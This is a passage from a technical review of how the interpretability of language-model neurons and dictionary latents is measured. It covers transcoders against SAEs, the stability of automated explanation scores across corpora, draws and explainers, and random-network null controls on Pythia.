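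The linear path handles the simple part of the MLP's computation, so the latents can be used for the rest. EleutherAI's pipeline, with Llama 3.1 70B as explainer and scorer, scored 500 latents per dictionary on detection and fuzzing, and 50 on simulation. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the SAE's score first and the skip transcoder's second. Every dictionary had 32 latents active per token.

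| Language model | Latents | Detection (%) | Fuzzing (%) | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 70.2 / 80.9 | 74.6 / 86.4 | 0.28 / 0.47 |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 72.7 / 83.8 | 78.4 / 89.5 | 0.35 / 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 71.7 / 79.4 | 77.2 / 85.7 | 0.34 / 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 75.8 / 79.6 | 80.5 / 84.6 | 0.35 / 0.44 |

The skip transcoder scored highest on every model and every measure. Replacing the MLP's output with the skip transcoder's raised the loss of Gemma 2 2B by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for the SAE. An ordinary transcoder on Pythia-160M scored 78.7% on detection and 85.4% on fuzzing, so most of the advantage comes from predicting the MLP's output from its input rather than from the linear path. The descriptions of transcoder latents also lost less accuracy on weak activations, so the scores do not reflect only the strongest ones.

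This agreement among three scores is better evidence than any single result in the neuron comparisons, but it doesn't explain why transcoders do better. A transcoder's encoder takes the MLP's input, which may be easier to describe in terms of text than the MLP's output, regardless of how a dictionary decomposes them. Training an SAE on the MLP's input would test this.

The transcoders also had more latents that were rarely active and fewer that were active very often, although the average number of active latents per token was the same. An unweighted sample of 500 latents from a transcoder will therefore contain more rare ones, which may have simpler triggers.

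The Gemma SAEs seem to have been a weak baseline. In the four layers the researchers examined in detail, the SAEs explained only 17–22% of the variance in the MLP's output, compared with 67–82% for the skip transcoders.

The advantage did not clearly extend to SAEBench's tests for known concepts. On sparse probing, SAEs did slightly better in the three Gemma layers with results for both, while skip transcoders did better in most layers of Pythia-160M. Absorption scores, where lower is better, varied wildly. In the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the SAE scored 81% and the skip transcoder 5%, but in layer 14 the SAE scored 0.1% and the skip transcoder 52%. Paulo and colleagues describe these results as noisy. Transcoder latents are easier to describe, as measured by the automated scores, but the study is not good evidence that they separate known concepts more reliably.

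### A test with known neurons

*Sparse Transformer* compares transcoders and SAEs without a judge. In its sparse model, every MLP output is a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron, so a dictionary that works as intended should find these vectors. The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at once, the same as the MLP. For each neuron, they found the latent whose output vector had the highest cosine similarity to the neuron's, then averaged these similarities over all neurons.

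The transcoder's average score was 0.709, compared with 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also scored highest with 4 or 16 active latents and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries. Results barely changed across three training runs of each dictionary, but every run used the same language model.

Like the detection score, this comparison needs a chance level. Vectors in this model have 256 entries, so by a standard estimate the best match among 8,192 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.24. Measured from that level, the transcoder's result is about twice the SAE's, a larger lead than the 53% in the paper. But a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so even the transcoder's typical best match is far from the true neuron.

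The test was fair to the SAE in one important respect, because an SAE with as many latents as there are neurons could have learned the true vectors. Instead, it learned other vectors that reconstructed the output well. The transcoder had the advantage of sharing the MLP's form, with a TopK rule and eight active units, but it kept its lead when the researchers changed the number of active latents or the type of sparsity.

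The dictionary types ranked differently here than in SAEBench. Of all the variants, Matryoshka dictionaries were the least similar to the true neurons, at 0.559 for the transcoder and 0.365 for the SAE, although they led several of SAEBench's tests for known concepts. A method can keep general concepts together and still be worse at finding the units that a model computes with. The experiment supports transcoders, but the researchers did not give the latents automated scores, so we can't tell whether the better dictionary would have scored higher.

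### What the comparisons hold equal

Researchers who compare the neurons of two models can't hold everything else equal, because the sparsity they are testing also affects how many neurons a model needs and how well it predicts text.

| Comparison | Loss | Width | Sparsity | Parameters | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues: SoLU and ordinary neurons | nearly equal | equal | differs by design | equal | random neurons |
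| *Sparse Transformer*: narrower dense model | equal | 8 times wider | differs by design | differ | random neurons |
| *Sparse Transformer*: equally wide dense model | lower in the dense model | equal | differs by design | equal | random neurons |
| Yang and colleagues: MoE-X and dense model on chess | nearly equal | equal for active neurons only | differs by design | equal for active ones only | equal |
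| Yang and colleagues: MoE-X Medium and SAE on GPT-2 Small | differs | differs | not matched | differ | differs |
| Herbst and colleagues: probes on experts and dense MLPs | not matched | differs | differs by design | roughly equal for active ones | best layer of each model |
| Paulo and colleagues: transcoder and SAE | same language model | equal dictionaries | equal | extra linear path in the skip version | equal |
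| *Sparse Transformer*: transcoder and SAE | same language model | equal dictionaries | equal | equal | equal |

The sparse model beats both of its wider baselines by a large margin, so neither poor prediction nor extra neurons can easily explain its result. MoE-X Medium's win over the SAE doesn't rule out such alternative explanations, because the experiment changed almost everything at once.

### The same kind of SAE on two models

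Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment that trains the same kind of SAE on two architectures and compares their automated scores. Karvonen and colleagues used a similar design when they trained SAEs on normal and random copies of Pythia-1B, but both copies have the same architecture.

The transcoder study contains a rougher example by accident. Its dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B have the same number of latents, the same number active per token and the same training text. With SAEs, Gemma looks more interpretable, scoring 75.8% against Llama's 71.7% on detection and 80.5% against 77.2% on fuzzing. With skip transcoders, the detection scores are almost equal, at 79.6% against 79.4%, and Llama leads on fuzzing by 85.7% to 84.6%. The language models are the same in both comparisons, so Gemma's apparent advantage depends on which dictionary the researcher chose.

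The quality of the SAEs makes the first result more doubtful. Gemma's SAEs scored better, but they explained at most 22% of the variance in the layers examined, while Llama's explained at least 58%. An SAE can leave out whatever is hard to describe, and the average score over its latents will not show the omission. The two language models also differ in size, training and developer, so even a stable gap in scores would be weak evidence about architecture.

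The 35 released models from *Sparse Transformer* would allow a much cleaner test. They share their training data, data order and random seed, and include a sparse and a dense model with the same loss. Researchers could train the same kind of SAE on the residual stream of both, at several levels of sparsity, and report each SAE's score along with the variance it explains. If the sparse model's latents scored higher at equal sparsity and equal variance explained, its advantage would extend beyond its neurons to the SAE latents of its residual stream.

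## How much scores change when the measurement is repeated

Most comparisons of architectures score each design once, on one body of text, with one selection of passages and one explainer. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Sinie van der Ben and colleagues at ETH Zürich changed these choices one at a time and scored the same features again. They conclude that such choices affect scores more than an SAE's architecture does, so a gap between two papers' scores may come entirely from differences in their scoring pipelines. The evidence is strong for single features but weaker for averages over hundreds of features, which researchers normally compare.

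### Scoring the same features again

The experiments used one BatchTopK SAE on Pythia-160M and another on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. The researchers picked features at random, aiming for about 250 active ones per model. Gemini Flash, one of Google's smaller models, wrote the descriptions and did all the scoring, by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. The researchers then varied four things:

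- Corpus: the Pile (the mixed text used to train the SAEs), C4 (web text), Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub.
- Draw: five selections of ten passages each, taken at random from the 100 that activate a feature most strongly.
- Explainer: Gemini Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.
- Wording: the original description or one of three paraphrases of it.

In a separate experiment they kept all of this fixed and compared BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard ReLU SAEs.

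Their main measure of stability is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the features' stable scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score when the measurement is repeated. By the usual convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good. Estimates can fall slightly below zero, which means that repeated scores of one feature are no more alike than scores of different features.

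The ICC is a ratio, so it does not measure the size of the error. Suppose repeated measurements of the same feature's score have a standard deviation of 0.05. The ICC is then 0.8 if the features' stable scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, but 0.2 if that standard deviation is only 0.025.

A second measure is the overlap between the top ten features from two runs. It is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists that share five features score 5/15, or 0.33. The study divides this score by the value expected from random lists, $k/(2N-k)$ for the top $k$ of $N$ features, and calls the result the lift. A lift of 1 means the overlap is what chance would produce. With 250 features, the random value is about 0.02, so sharing five of ten gives a lift of about 16.

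The table gives the ICC for each kind of change, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

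Wording makes little difference to simulation and detection. With detection on Pythia, about nine of the ten best features are the same under two paraphrases. Gemini Flash both wrote and judged the paraphrases, which may have raised the scores slightly, but simulation and detection stayed at about 0.8 or higher when GPT-4o mini wrote them instead.

Drawing new passages changes scores far more. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one draw overlap with the top ten on another about as much as two random lists would. For one latent in the Pythia SAE that responds to algebra, the explainer gave nearly the same description on all five draws (algebraic equations, variable assignments and mathematical expressions), yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Since the description hardly changed, the passages used for scoring must have caused most of the variation. The study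 found that descriptions stayed similar even where scores varied widely, so researchers can't check whether scores are stable simply by comparing descriptions.

A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently on different text. One Pythia latent got a description about bacteria and infection on the Pile and one about computer viruses on GitHub code. Both descriptions had high simulation scores, and both could be right. But the researchers also found instability between the Pile and C4, and specialised features can hardly explain that, because both corpora are general text.

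#### Why the four scores behave differently

Van der Ben and colleagues call detection the most stable score overall, even though its ICC across draws is poor. Detection scores change little between draws (the algebra latent scored 0.65 on every draw), but the ICC is low because the features differ from each other even less. Within a single draw on Pythia, the features' detection scores have a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06. Combined with an ICC of 0.18, this implies that a new draw typically moves a feature's score by about 0.05, or one answer in 20, while the features' stable scores differ by only about 0.02.

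Coarse scores also affect the lists of best features, because detection with ten active and ten inactive passages can only move in steps of 0.05, so many features probably tie for the top places. On Pythia, changing the explainer gave a good ICC of 0.75 but a lift of only 2.6, so the two top-ten lists usually shared at most one feature.

Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, including paraphrases, and the researchers advise against relying on it alone. But the average fuzzing score in this study was only about 0.51 to 0.57, and guessing gives 0.5. A test on which almost every feature scores near chance can't rank features reliably. Paulo and colleagues used a different pipeline in their transcoder study and got fuzzing scores of 75–90%, so the instability may be specific to this version of the test.

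The simulation results may also depend on the implementation. The paper defines the score in the usual way, token by token, but the prompt in its appendix has the scorer give one number per text. If the researchers used that prompt as printed, each correlation was computed from far fewer separate predictions than usual and would vary more from draw to draw.

### Why an average can be steadier than its features

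If errors in single features are independent, they largely cancel in an average. An error that moves a typical feature by 0.27 moves the average of 239 features, the number in the Pythia draw experiment, by less than 0.02. The average simulation scores moved much more than that:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Gap | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
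| 1 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.055 | 0.611 | 0.604 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.068 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.063 | 0.629 | 0.600 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.085 | −0.004 | 0.618 | 0.603 | 0.015 |
| 5 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.004 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.015 |

The average simulation score on Pythia varies by 0.65 across repeated measurements, from −0.12 to 0.52. Independent errors cannot explain this range, so something must have shifted most features' scores together. The shifts occurred in the same order, and by nearly the same amounts, on a second language model with a different SAE. Perhaps the same random seed picked passages at the same positions in every feature's list, so that some draws had more variation in activation to predict than others.

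Whatever the cause, the shift almost disappears when one model's average is subtracted from the other's. The gap between Pythia and Apertus stays between −0.004 and 0.068, which is about as much variation as chance would produce in samples of this size. Two papers that used different draws could report simulation averages half a point apart for the same SAE, but a study that scores both models on the same draw does not have this problem.

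The shared shift also lowers the ICC, because this version of the measure counts it as instability within each feature. A rough correction for the shift, based on the published averages and standard deviations, raises the ICC for simulation across draws to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, which is still very poor. The warning therefore still applies to anyone who uses simulation scores to choose individual features, for example to steer a model or trace a computation.

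Average detection scores barely change across draws. Across the four corpora on Pythia, the detection average is lowest on the Pile (0.655) and highest on code (0.688), but the simulation average falls from 0.705 on the Pile to 0.567 on code, its lowest value.

### How large is the effect of architecture?

The study's main result comes from a variance decomposition, which divides the variation in scores among its possible sources. In the main text, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, and architecture accounts for less than 7%. In the appendix, these figures are 50% and 2%. The table shows the appendix figures as percentages, again with Pythia first.

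| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

These shares add up to about 100% in every row, so they leave out the ordinary differences between features. More importantly, they seem to compare two different kinds of variation. The effect of a draw can show up in each feature separately, but the effect of architecture can only show up as a difference between averages, because a feature in one SAE has no counterpart in another.

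The published averages support this reading. For simulation on Pythia, the variance between the three architectures' averages is about 0.006, while a single feature's score has a variance of about 0.13 across draws. That ratio of about 1 to 22 is close to the ratio of 2% to 50% in the table, and the same calculation for detection also roughly matches the table. About 0.06 of the 0.13 comes from a shift that all features share, which cancels if both architectures get the same draw. The remaining 0.07 shrinks to about 0.0003 in an average over 250 features, a twentieth of the variance between architectures. So the claim that pipeline choices outweigh architecture holds for the score of one feature, but not for a comparison of averages from a shared pipeline.

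The study also reports the size of the architecture effect directly, as Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{s},$$

where $\bar{x}_A$ and $\bar{x}_B$ are the two averages and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation between features. The largest effect on Pythia was −0.44, for Matryoshka against standard SAEs on simulation, with averages of 0.602 and 0.756. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a random standard latent would beat a random Matryoshka latent about 62% of the time. With 250 features per design, luck in the choice of features would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.06, so this gap of 0.15 is too large to dismiss as sampling noise.

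A worse problem is that different scores favour different SAEs. For the same two SAEs, $d$ was −0.10 on purity and 0.01 on fuzzing, and Matryoshka did slightly better on detection, at 0.678 against 0.658. Scoring more features can't resolve this contradiction, and would only make researchers more certain that the scores rank the two designs differently.

On Apertus, some differences between architectures appear substantial from the paper's averages, although it describes them all as small. BatchTopK scored 0.700 on detection and Matryoshka 0.619, a $d$ of about 0.7. On simulation, Matryoshka scored higher, at 0.675 compared with 0.508 for BatchTopK.

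Even these gaps may not come from architecture. Several of the study's experiments appear to share the same basic condition, with the BatchTopK SAE, text from the Pile, and Gemini Flash as explainer and scorer. On Apertus, this condition averaged 0.694 on detection in the corpus experiment and 0.703 in the paraphrase experiment, but only 0.617 in the explainer experiment, where its simulation score was 0.672. The 0.617 and 0.672 are almost identical to Matryoshka's scores. The reason is unclear, but an unlabelled difference in set-up can evidently move an average as far as a change of architecture does.

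The ranking of the two language models also changes between experiments. Apertus scores higher than Pythia on detection in the corpus and paraphrase experiments, but lower in the draw and explainer experiments. A shared draw therefore gives a steady comparison within an experiment, but the result may still depend on parts of the set-up that did not vary in that experiment.

### How precise a comparison of averages can be

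A simple calculation shows how large a gap has to be before chance in the choice of features stops being a good explanation. If each model's features have scores with a standard deviation of $s$, and a researcher scores $n$ features from each, the 95% margin on the difference between the averages is about

$$1.96\, s \sqrt{2/n}.$$

With a standard deviation of 0.15, the margin is 0.042 for 100 features per model and 0.026 for 250. The hypothetical gap in the opening section, 0.80 against 0.75, would be slightly larger than the first margin and nearly twice the second. These margins already include independent measurement error in individual features, because that error is part of the observed standard deviation.

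Scoring more features usually reduces the margin of error more than repeating draws on the same ones. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.15 and the ICC is 0.2, so most of the variation is measurement error. Scoring 100 features per model on five draws each and averaging gives a margin of error of 0.025. Scoring 500 features per model once takes about as much computation and gives 0.019. But several draws, unlike a larger sample from one draw, can reveal a shift that affects all features together, as in the simulation results above.

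The margin leaves out several things that no number of features can fix.

A sample of 250 features shows how well one training run scored, but a second run of the same architecture might score differently. If the average scores of such runs have a standard deviation of 0.02, a comparison of one run per architecture has a margin of error of at least 0.055, even if the researcher scores every feature perfectly. The study trained or downloaded one SAE per architecture for each language model, so its results don't show how much scores vary between runs. The intervals in *Sparse Transformer* also leave out this variation.

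It also treats the corpus as fixed. If one model has more features for code, a test on GitHub text will include more of them than a test on Wikipedia. The corpus also determines which features a researcher can score. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active on the Pile sample, 215 were active on Wikipedia and 190 on all four corpora. Requiring ten active passages per feature would have excluded about half of the Apertus features.

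A shared pipeline can suit one model better than the other. An extra test limited descriptions to ten words, which lowered simulation and detection scores on Apertus but made little difference on Pythia. Applying the same limit to both models would therefore have changed the gap between their scores.

Researchers comparing architectures need to estimate how much the gap in scores changes when they repeat the whole comparison. Van der Ben and colleagues showed that individual scores are unstable, which is a good reason to worry that the gap is too. But they compared their three architectures under a single set of conditions, so they did not measure how much the gap changes.

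### The stability check and the reporting checklist

The study proposes a test that researchers can run before they interpret a difference in scores. They choose one part of the pipeline to repeat, by default the random draw because repeating it takes the fewest resources, and score the same features several times. They then calculate the ICC and the lift. The scores fail if the ICC is below 0.5 or the lift is below 2. Passing is a minimum condition and doesn't guarantee that a score is valid.

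No score in the study reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws on either model, including detection, whose average moved by only 0.018 on Pythia and 0.005 on Apertus. The check therefore works well for picking out particular features but is too strict for comparing averages. It can also be too lenient for that purpose, because a change of corpus could raise one architecture's average and lower the other's while the ranking of features within each stayed stable.

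A small addition would make this method work for comparing architectures. The researcher would score both architectures on several draws and corpora and report the difference in average scores for each. If the sign of the difference changes from one draw or corpus to another, the ranking is not reliable. Pythia scores higher than Apertus on detection in all five draws above, but on simulation in only four.

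The accompanying checklist asks each paper to report:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus;
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them;
- the number of independent draws;
- the explainer's name and version;
- at least one measure of stability.

It doesn't include the scorer, which the study kept fixed and acknowledges as another possible source of instability. It also omits the number of features and the rule for excluding inactive ones. Readers need the number of features to calculate a margin of error, and the exclusion rule to tell whether two papers averaged over the same kinds of feature.

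### When a better explainer changes the result

Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini are similarly strong models, so swapping them is a mild test. Average detection scores differed by less than 0.01 between the two on both language models. Simulation scores changed more when GPT-4o mini replaced Gemini Flash as explainer. The average rose from 0.740 to 0.753 on Pythia and from 0.672 to 0.709 on Apertus, which reduced the gap between Pythia and Apertus from 0.068 to 0.044.

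Scores change more when the models used as explainer or scorer differ more in strength. Paulo and colleagues found that larger explainers wrote descriptions with higher scores, and that a smaller scorer lowered detection and fuzzing scores. The median detection score for Llama 70B's descriptions was only 0.23 higher than for descriptions taken from other features, so the explainer's entire contribution lay within that gap. A weak explainer can lose a good part of it even when the features stay the same.

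This biases a comparison if the two models have different kinds of features. Suppose features for particular words score 0.85 with any explainer, while features for abstract ideas score 0.60 with a weak explainer and 0.80 with a strong one. Model A has 80% word features and model B has 50%, with the rest being features for abstract ideas. A averages 0.80 and B 0.725 with the weak explainer, but 0.84 and 0.825 with the strong one, so A's lead shrinks from 0.075 to 0.015. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives a real example within single dictionaries, where the deficit of dominant latents varied widely with the choice of explainer and judge.

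A stronger pipeline can also raise scores by allowing a feature to have more than one description. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this for neurons. One language model reads the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a broad description that keeps every plausible pattern. A second model splits this description into single conditions, and the pipeline groups those with similar meanings. Another model then rewrites each group's description over about five rounds, guided by its earlier attempts and their scores. The score measures how well the predicted activations correlate with the real ones.

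The researchers tested four layers in each of three language models:

| Language model | Concepts per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting the descriptions raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, with the same neurons and number of concepts. That gain is larger than many reported differences between architectures. Unless the final scores come from new passages, some of the gain may come from fitting the descriptions to the test, because the rewriting model is given each attempt's score.

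Liu and colleagues also report higher scores than methods that write one description in a single pass. We can't check this from the table, because both of its columns use the same groups of concepts. The table shows that neurons with an average of two or more apparent meanings can have correlations around 0.6. The pipeline scores each description against the passages for its own group of concepts, so a high score means that the separate parts are predictable but is no evidence that the neuron has a single meaning. A researcher who used this method on one architecture and a single short description on the other could make the first look more interpretable even if its neurons were more polysemantic. The 15-word limit in DAME is one way to prevent this, but it penalises features whose single meaning takes longer to explain.

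### The same neurons, counted differently

The dispute over Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay shows how much a figure can change when the tools and definitions change. Each neuron has a positive and a negative pole, one for each sign of its activation. In passages quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

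Many readers compare the 90% with Cammarata's 2023 figure of 1.7% for GPT-2 XL. thezvi objects to this comparison because the model, the unit and the criterion all differ. It is fairer to compare the 1.7% with the later figure of about 70% for GPT-2 XL, since only the tools and the criterion changed. Sampling error on the 70% estimate is about 4 percentage points either way, so it can't explain the rise.

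The share of units counted as monosemantic can depend on whether a researcher counts whole neurons or poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation). Suppose 90% of poles have one main meaning. The share of neurons whose poles both meet that standard is 80% if the failures all fall on different neurons, and 90% if they fall in pairs on the same neurons. But a neuron's two poles can each have one main meaning and still be unrelated. A researcher who counts whole neurons could call that neuron polysemantic, while one who counts poles would record two successes. The monosemantic share could therefore be 90% by one count and far lower by the other, on identical activations.

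The criterion leaves even more room for judgment. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as one concept with offshoots, and thinks a neuron with two or three meanings should count as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also doubts that describing a neuron's main function can ever guarantee a complete picture of what it does. Offshoots could be very important for predicting a model's behaviour even if they hardly affect how a neuron is named.

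Another choice is whether to interpret a neuron by its input or its output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the token "John" in two unrelated contexts. It has two meanings if judged by what activates it, but one if judged by what it adds to the model's computation.

Better tools can also make sense of neurons that looked uninterpretable. In a large language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. These inputs seemed unrelated until Cammarata decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" there too. An explainer that can't decode such addresses or read Bengali would describe this neuron poorly, which would lower the model's automated score.

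This doesn't show that the 90% figure is wrong. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical paper is due. But neither the rise on GPT-2 XL nor the higher figure for Qwen3-32B measures an effect of architecture. thezvi reads the essay as finding roughly similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models, whereas Herbst and colleagues' probes showed a clear advantage for mixtures of experts. To test which is right, the same judges would have to rate the same kind of unit from both types of model, with the same tools and without knowing which model each unit came from, as Anthropic's judges did for SoLU.

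## Controls with random models

A score can be stable across repetitions and still be high for a network that has learned nothing. Researchers check for this with a null model, a network with random weights that they score in the same way as the trained one. If the random network scores as high as the trained one, a high score is not evidence of what training produced.

### Trained and random versions of Pythia

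Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The study first appeared in January 2025 and became a paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It compares five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
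- a model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place (the vectors that stand for tokens at the model's input and output);
- "step 0", the random weights from which Pythia's developers began training;
- a noise control, which has the trained weights but receives a fresh random vector every time a token occurs, so its activations depend on noise and not on the words.

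The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of each version, with 32 latents active per token and 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and scored them, mainly by fuzzing (judging whether the marked tokens fit the description) and also by detection.

On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing curves of the trained model and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection results were similar. Scores rose with model size for every version except the control. They fell towards the later layers in the three smallest models but not in the 1-billion-parameter model.

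The paper gives these averages only as curves, but its appendix prints fuzzing AUROCs for single latents from Pythia-6.9B, two per layer, chosen at random:

| Layer | Trained | Random weights, trained embeddings | Noise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.961, 0.970 | 0.803, 0.932 | 0.503, 0.497 |
| 4 | 0.993, 0.841 | 0.620, 0.948 | 0.464, 0.565 |
| 8 | 0.797, 0.962 | 0.833, 0.660 | 0.532, 0.531 |
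| 12 | 0.839, 0.967 | 0.917, 0.926 | 0.483, 0.525 |
| 16 | 0.957, 0.867 | 0.969, 0.665 | 0.472, 0.485 |

The columns average 0.92, 0.83 and 0.51. With ten latents in each, the trained model's lead of 0.09 could be chance. The full experiment is more precise, but if scores vary as much as they do in this table, 100 latents per SAE still give a margin of error of about 0.03 on the gap in any one layer. Overlapping curves therefore rule out a large effect of training on the score, but not an effect of 0.02 or 0.03. Many reported gaps between SAE architectures are no bigger than that.

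The overlap does not seem to come from a poor choice of SAE. It persisted when the researchers trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text, and when they varied the dictionary size on Pythia-160M. In one check, on Pythia-1B, they trained SAEs with only twice as many latents as the activation vector has entries, and four active at once. These SAEs were clearly worse at reconstruction but got about the same automated scores, which is a problem for the score itself.

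The type of randomness also matters. On the other SAE metrics, models with matched random weights resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 models did, especially at larger sizes. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the overall scale of the weights, and the matched models keep the trained scale. Using only step 0 as the null model would have shown a larger effect of training.

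### Why a random network scores well

A random network still converts the word "tasks" to the same input vector every time. Each layer adds something to that vector, but a random layer still gives the same output for the same input, so "tasks" leaves a recognisable trace many layers later. An SAE can learn a separate latent for this trace. The explainer is then given passages with the same word marked in each, and few patterns are easier to describe. The paper's examples from random versions of Pythia-6.9B include latents for "tasks" in layer 24, "small" in layer 12 and "trainers" in layer 12.

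A short calculation shows why random weights need not destroy sparse structure. Suppose an activation vector is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a long list of quantities that are mostly near zero, the columns of $D$ are their directions, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon .$$

The same sparse quantities are still there, along new directions.

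Real layers are not linear, so Heap and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data, in which 512 sparse features shared 256 dimensions and about five were active at once. The SAEs could reconstruct these data with much sparser codes than they needed for Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. After both datasets passed through a random two-layer MLP, the difference was much smaller, which suggests that a random network can create sparse structure as well as preserve it. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in Pythia.

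Sparsity alone can't explain the high scores, though. A description can predict a latent's activity only if that activity depends on the words in the input, and in the noise control it does not. Unlike the control, the random versions have a consistent vector for each token.

The appendix also contains wrong descriptions that scored well. One latent in a random network is active on "unted", in words such as "haunted" and "undaunted", but its description, which is about the fragment "ol", scored 0.93. A latent in the trained network is active on "Kre", in names such as Kreikas and Kregen, but its description, which is about the prefix "Re", as in "return", scored 0.96. Perhaps the scorer relied on the same fragment being marked repeatedly. The explanation-free rules in the next section exploit shortcuts of this kind.

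### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected the trained models to have more complex latents even where the scores were equal, and they devised a simple measure to check. They take the passages that activate a latent most strongly and add up its activation on each distinct token. If $p_t$ is the share of the total that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t .$$

A latent that is active only on "clarinet" has an entropy of 0. If half its activation falls on "clarinet", a quarter on "flute" and a quarter on "oboe", the entropy is 1.5 bits. The values in the appendix all lie between 0 and 1, so the researchers apparently rescaled them.

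Entropy rises from layer to layer in the trained models, tends to stay low in the random models, and is high everywhere in the noise control. Among the four latents from layers 12 and 16 in the table above, the trained ones average 0.91 on fuzzing and 0.39 on entropy, while the random ones average 0.87 and 0.05. One of the trained latents, which responds to numbers in addresses and formal documents, scores 0.957, and one of the random ones, which responds to the word "record", scores 0.969.

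High entropy is informative only alongside the score, since the noise control has the highest entropy. In the random models, latents that were active on more kinds of token got worse descriptions. In the trained model this relationship was weaker, and some latents had both high entropy and a high score, meaning that one description covered their activity on many different tokens.

An average can hide this. Suppose 90% of a random model's latents respond to single tokens and score 0.95, while the other 10% respond to many tokens and score 0.60, for an average of 0.915. In the trained model, only 40% respond to single tokens, again scoring 0.95, while the other 60% respond to many tokens and score 0.80, for an average of 0.86. The random model has the higher average, although the trained model's many-token latents have much better descriptions and are six times as numerous.

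Entropy is also only a rough measure of what a model has learned, because it ignores context. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread) describes a dictionary with more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical writing. These latents have entropy near zero, but a network has to use the surrounding text to produce them.

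### Evidence that training makes a difference

Bricken and colleagues had already run a random control on a one-layer model. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, which keeps the numbers but destroys their arrangement, and trained an SAE on the result. Many latents responded to single tokens, such as "file" and "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not find a sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training had created richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone could supply. According to Heap and colleagues, automated scores in that study also differed between the trained and random models.

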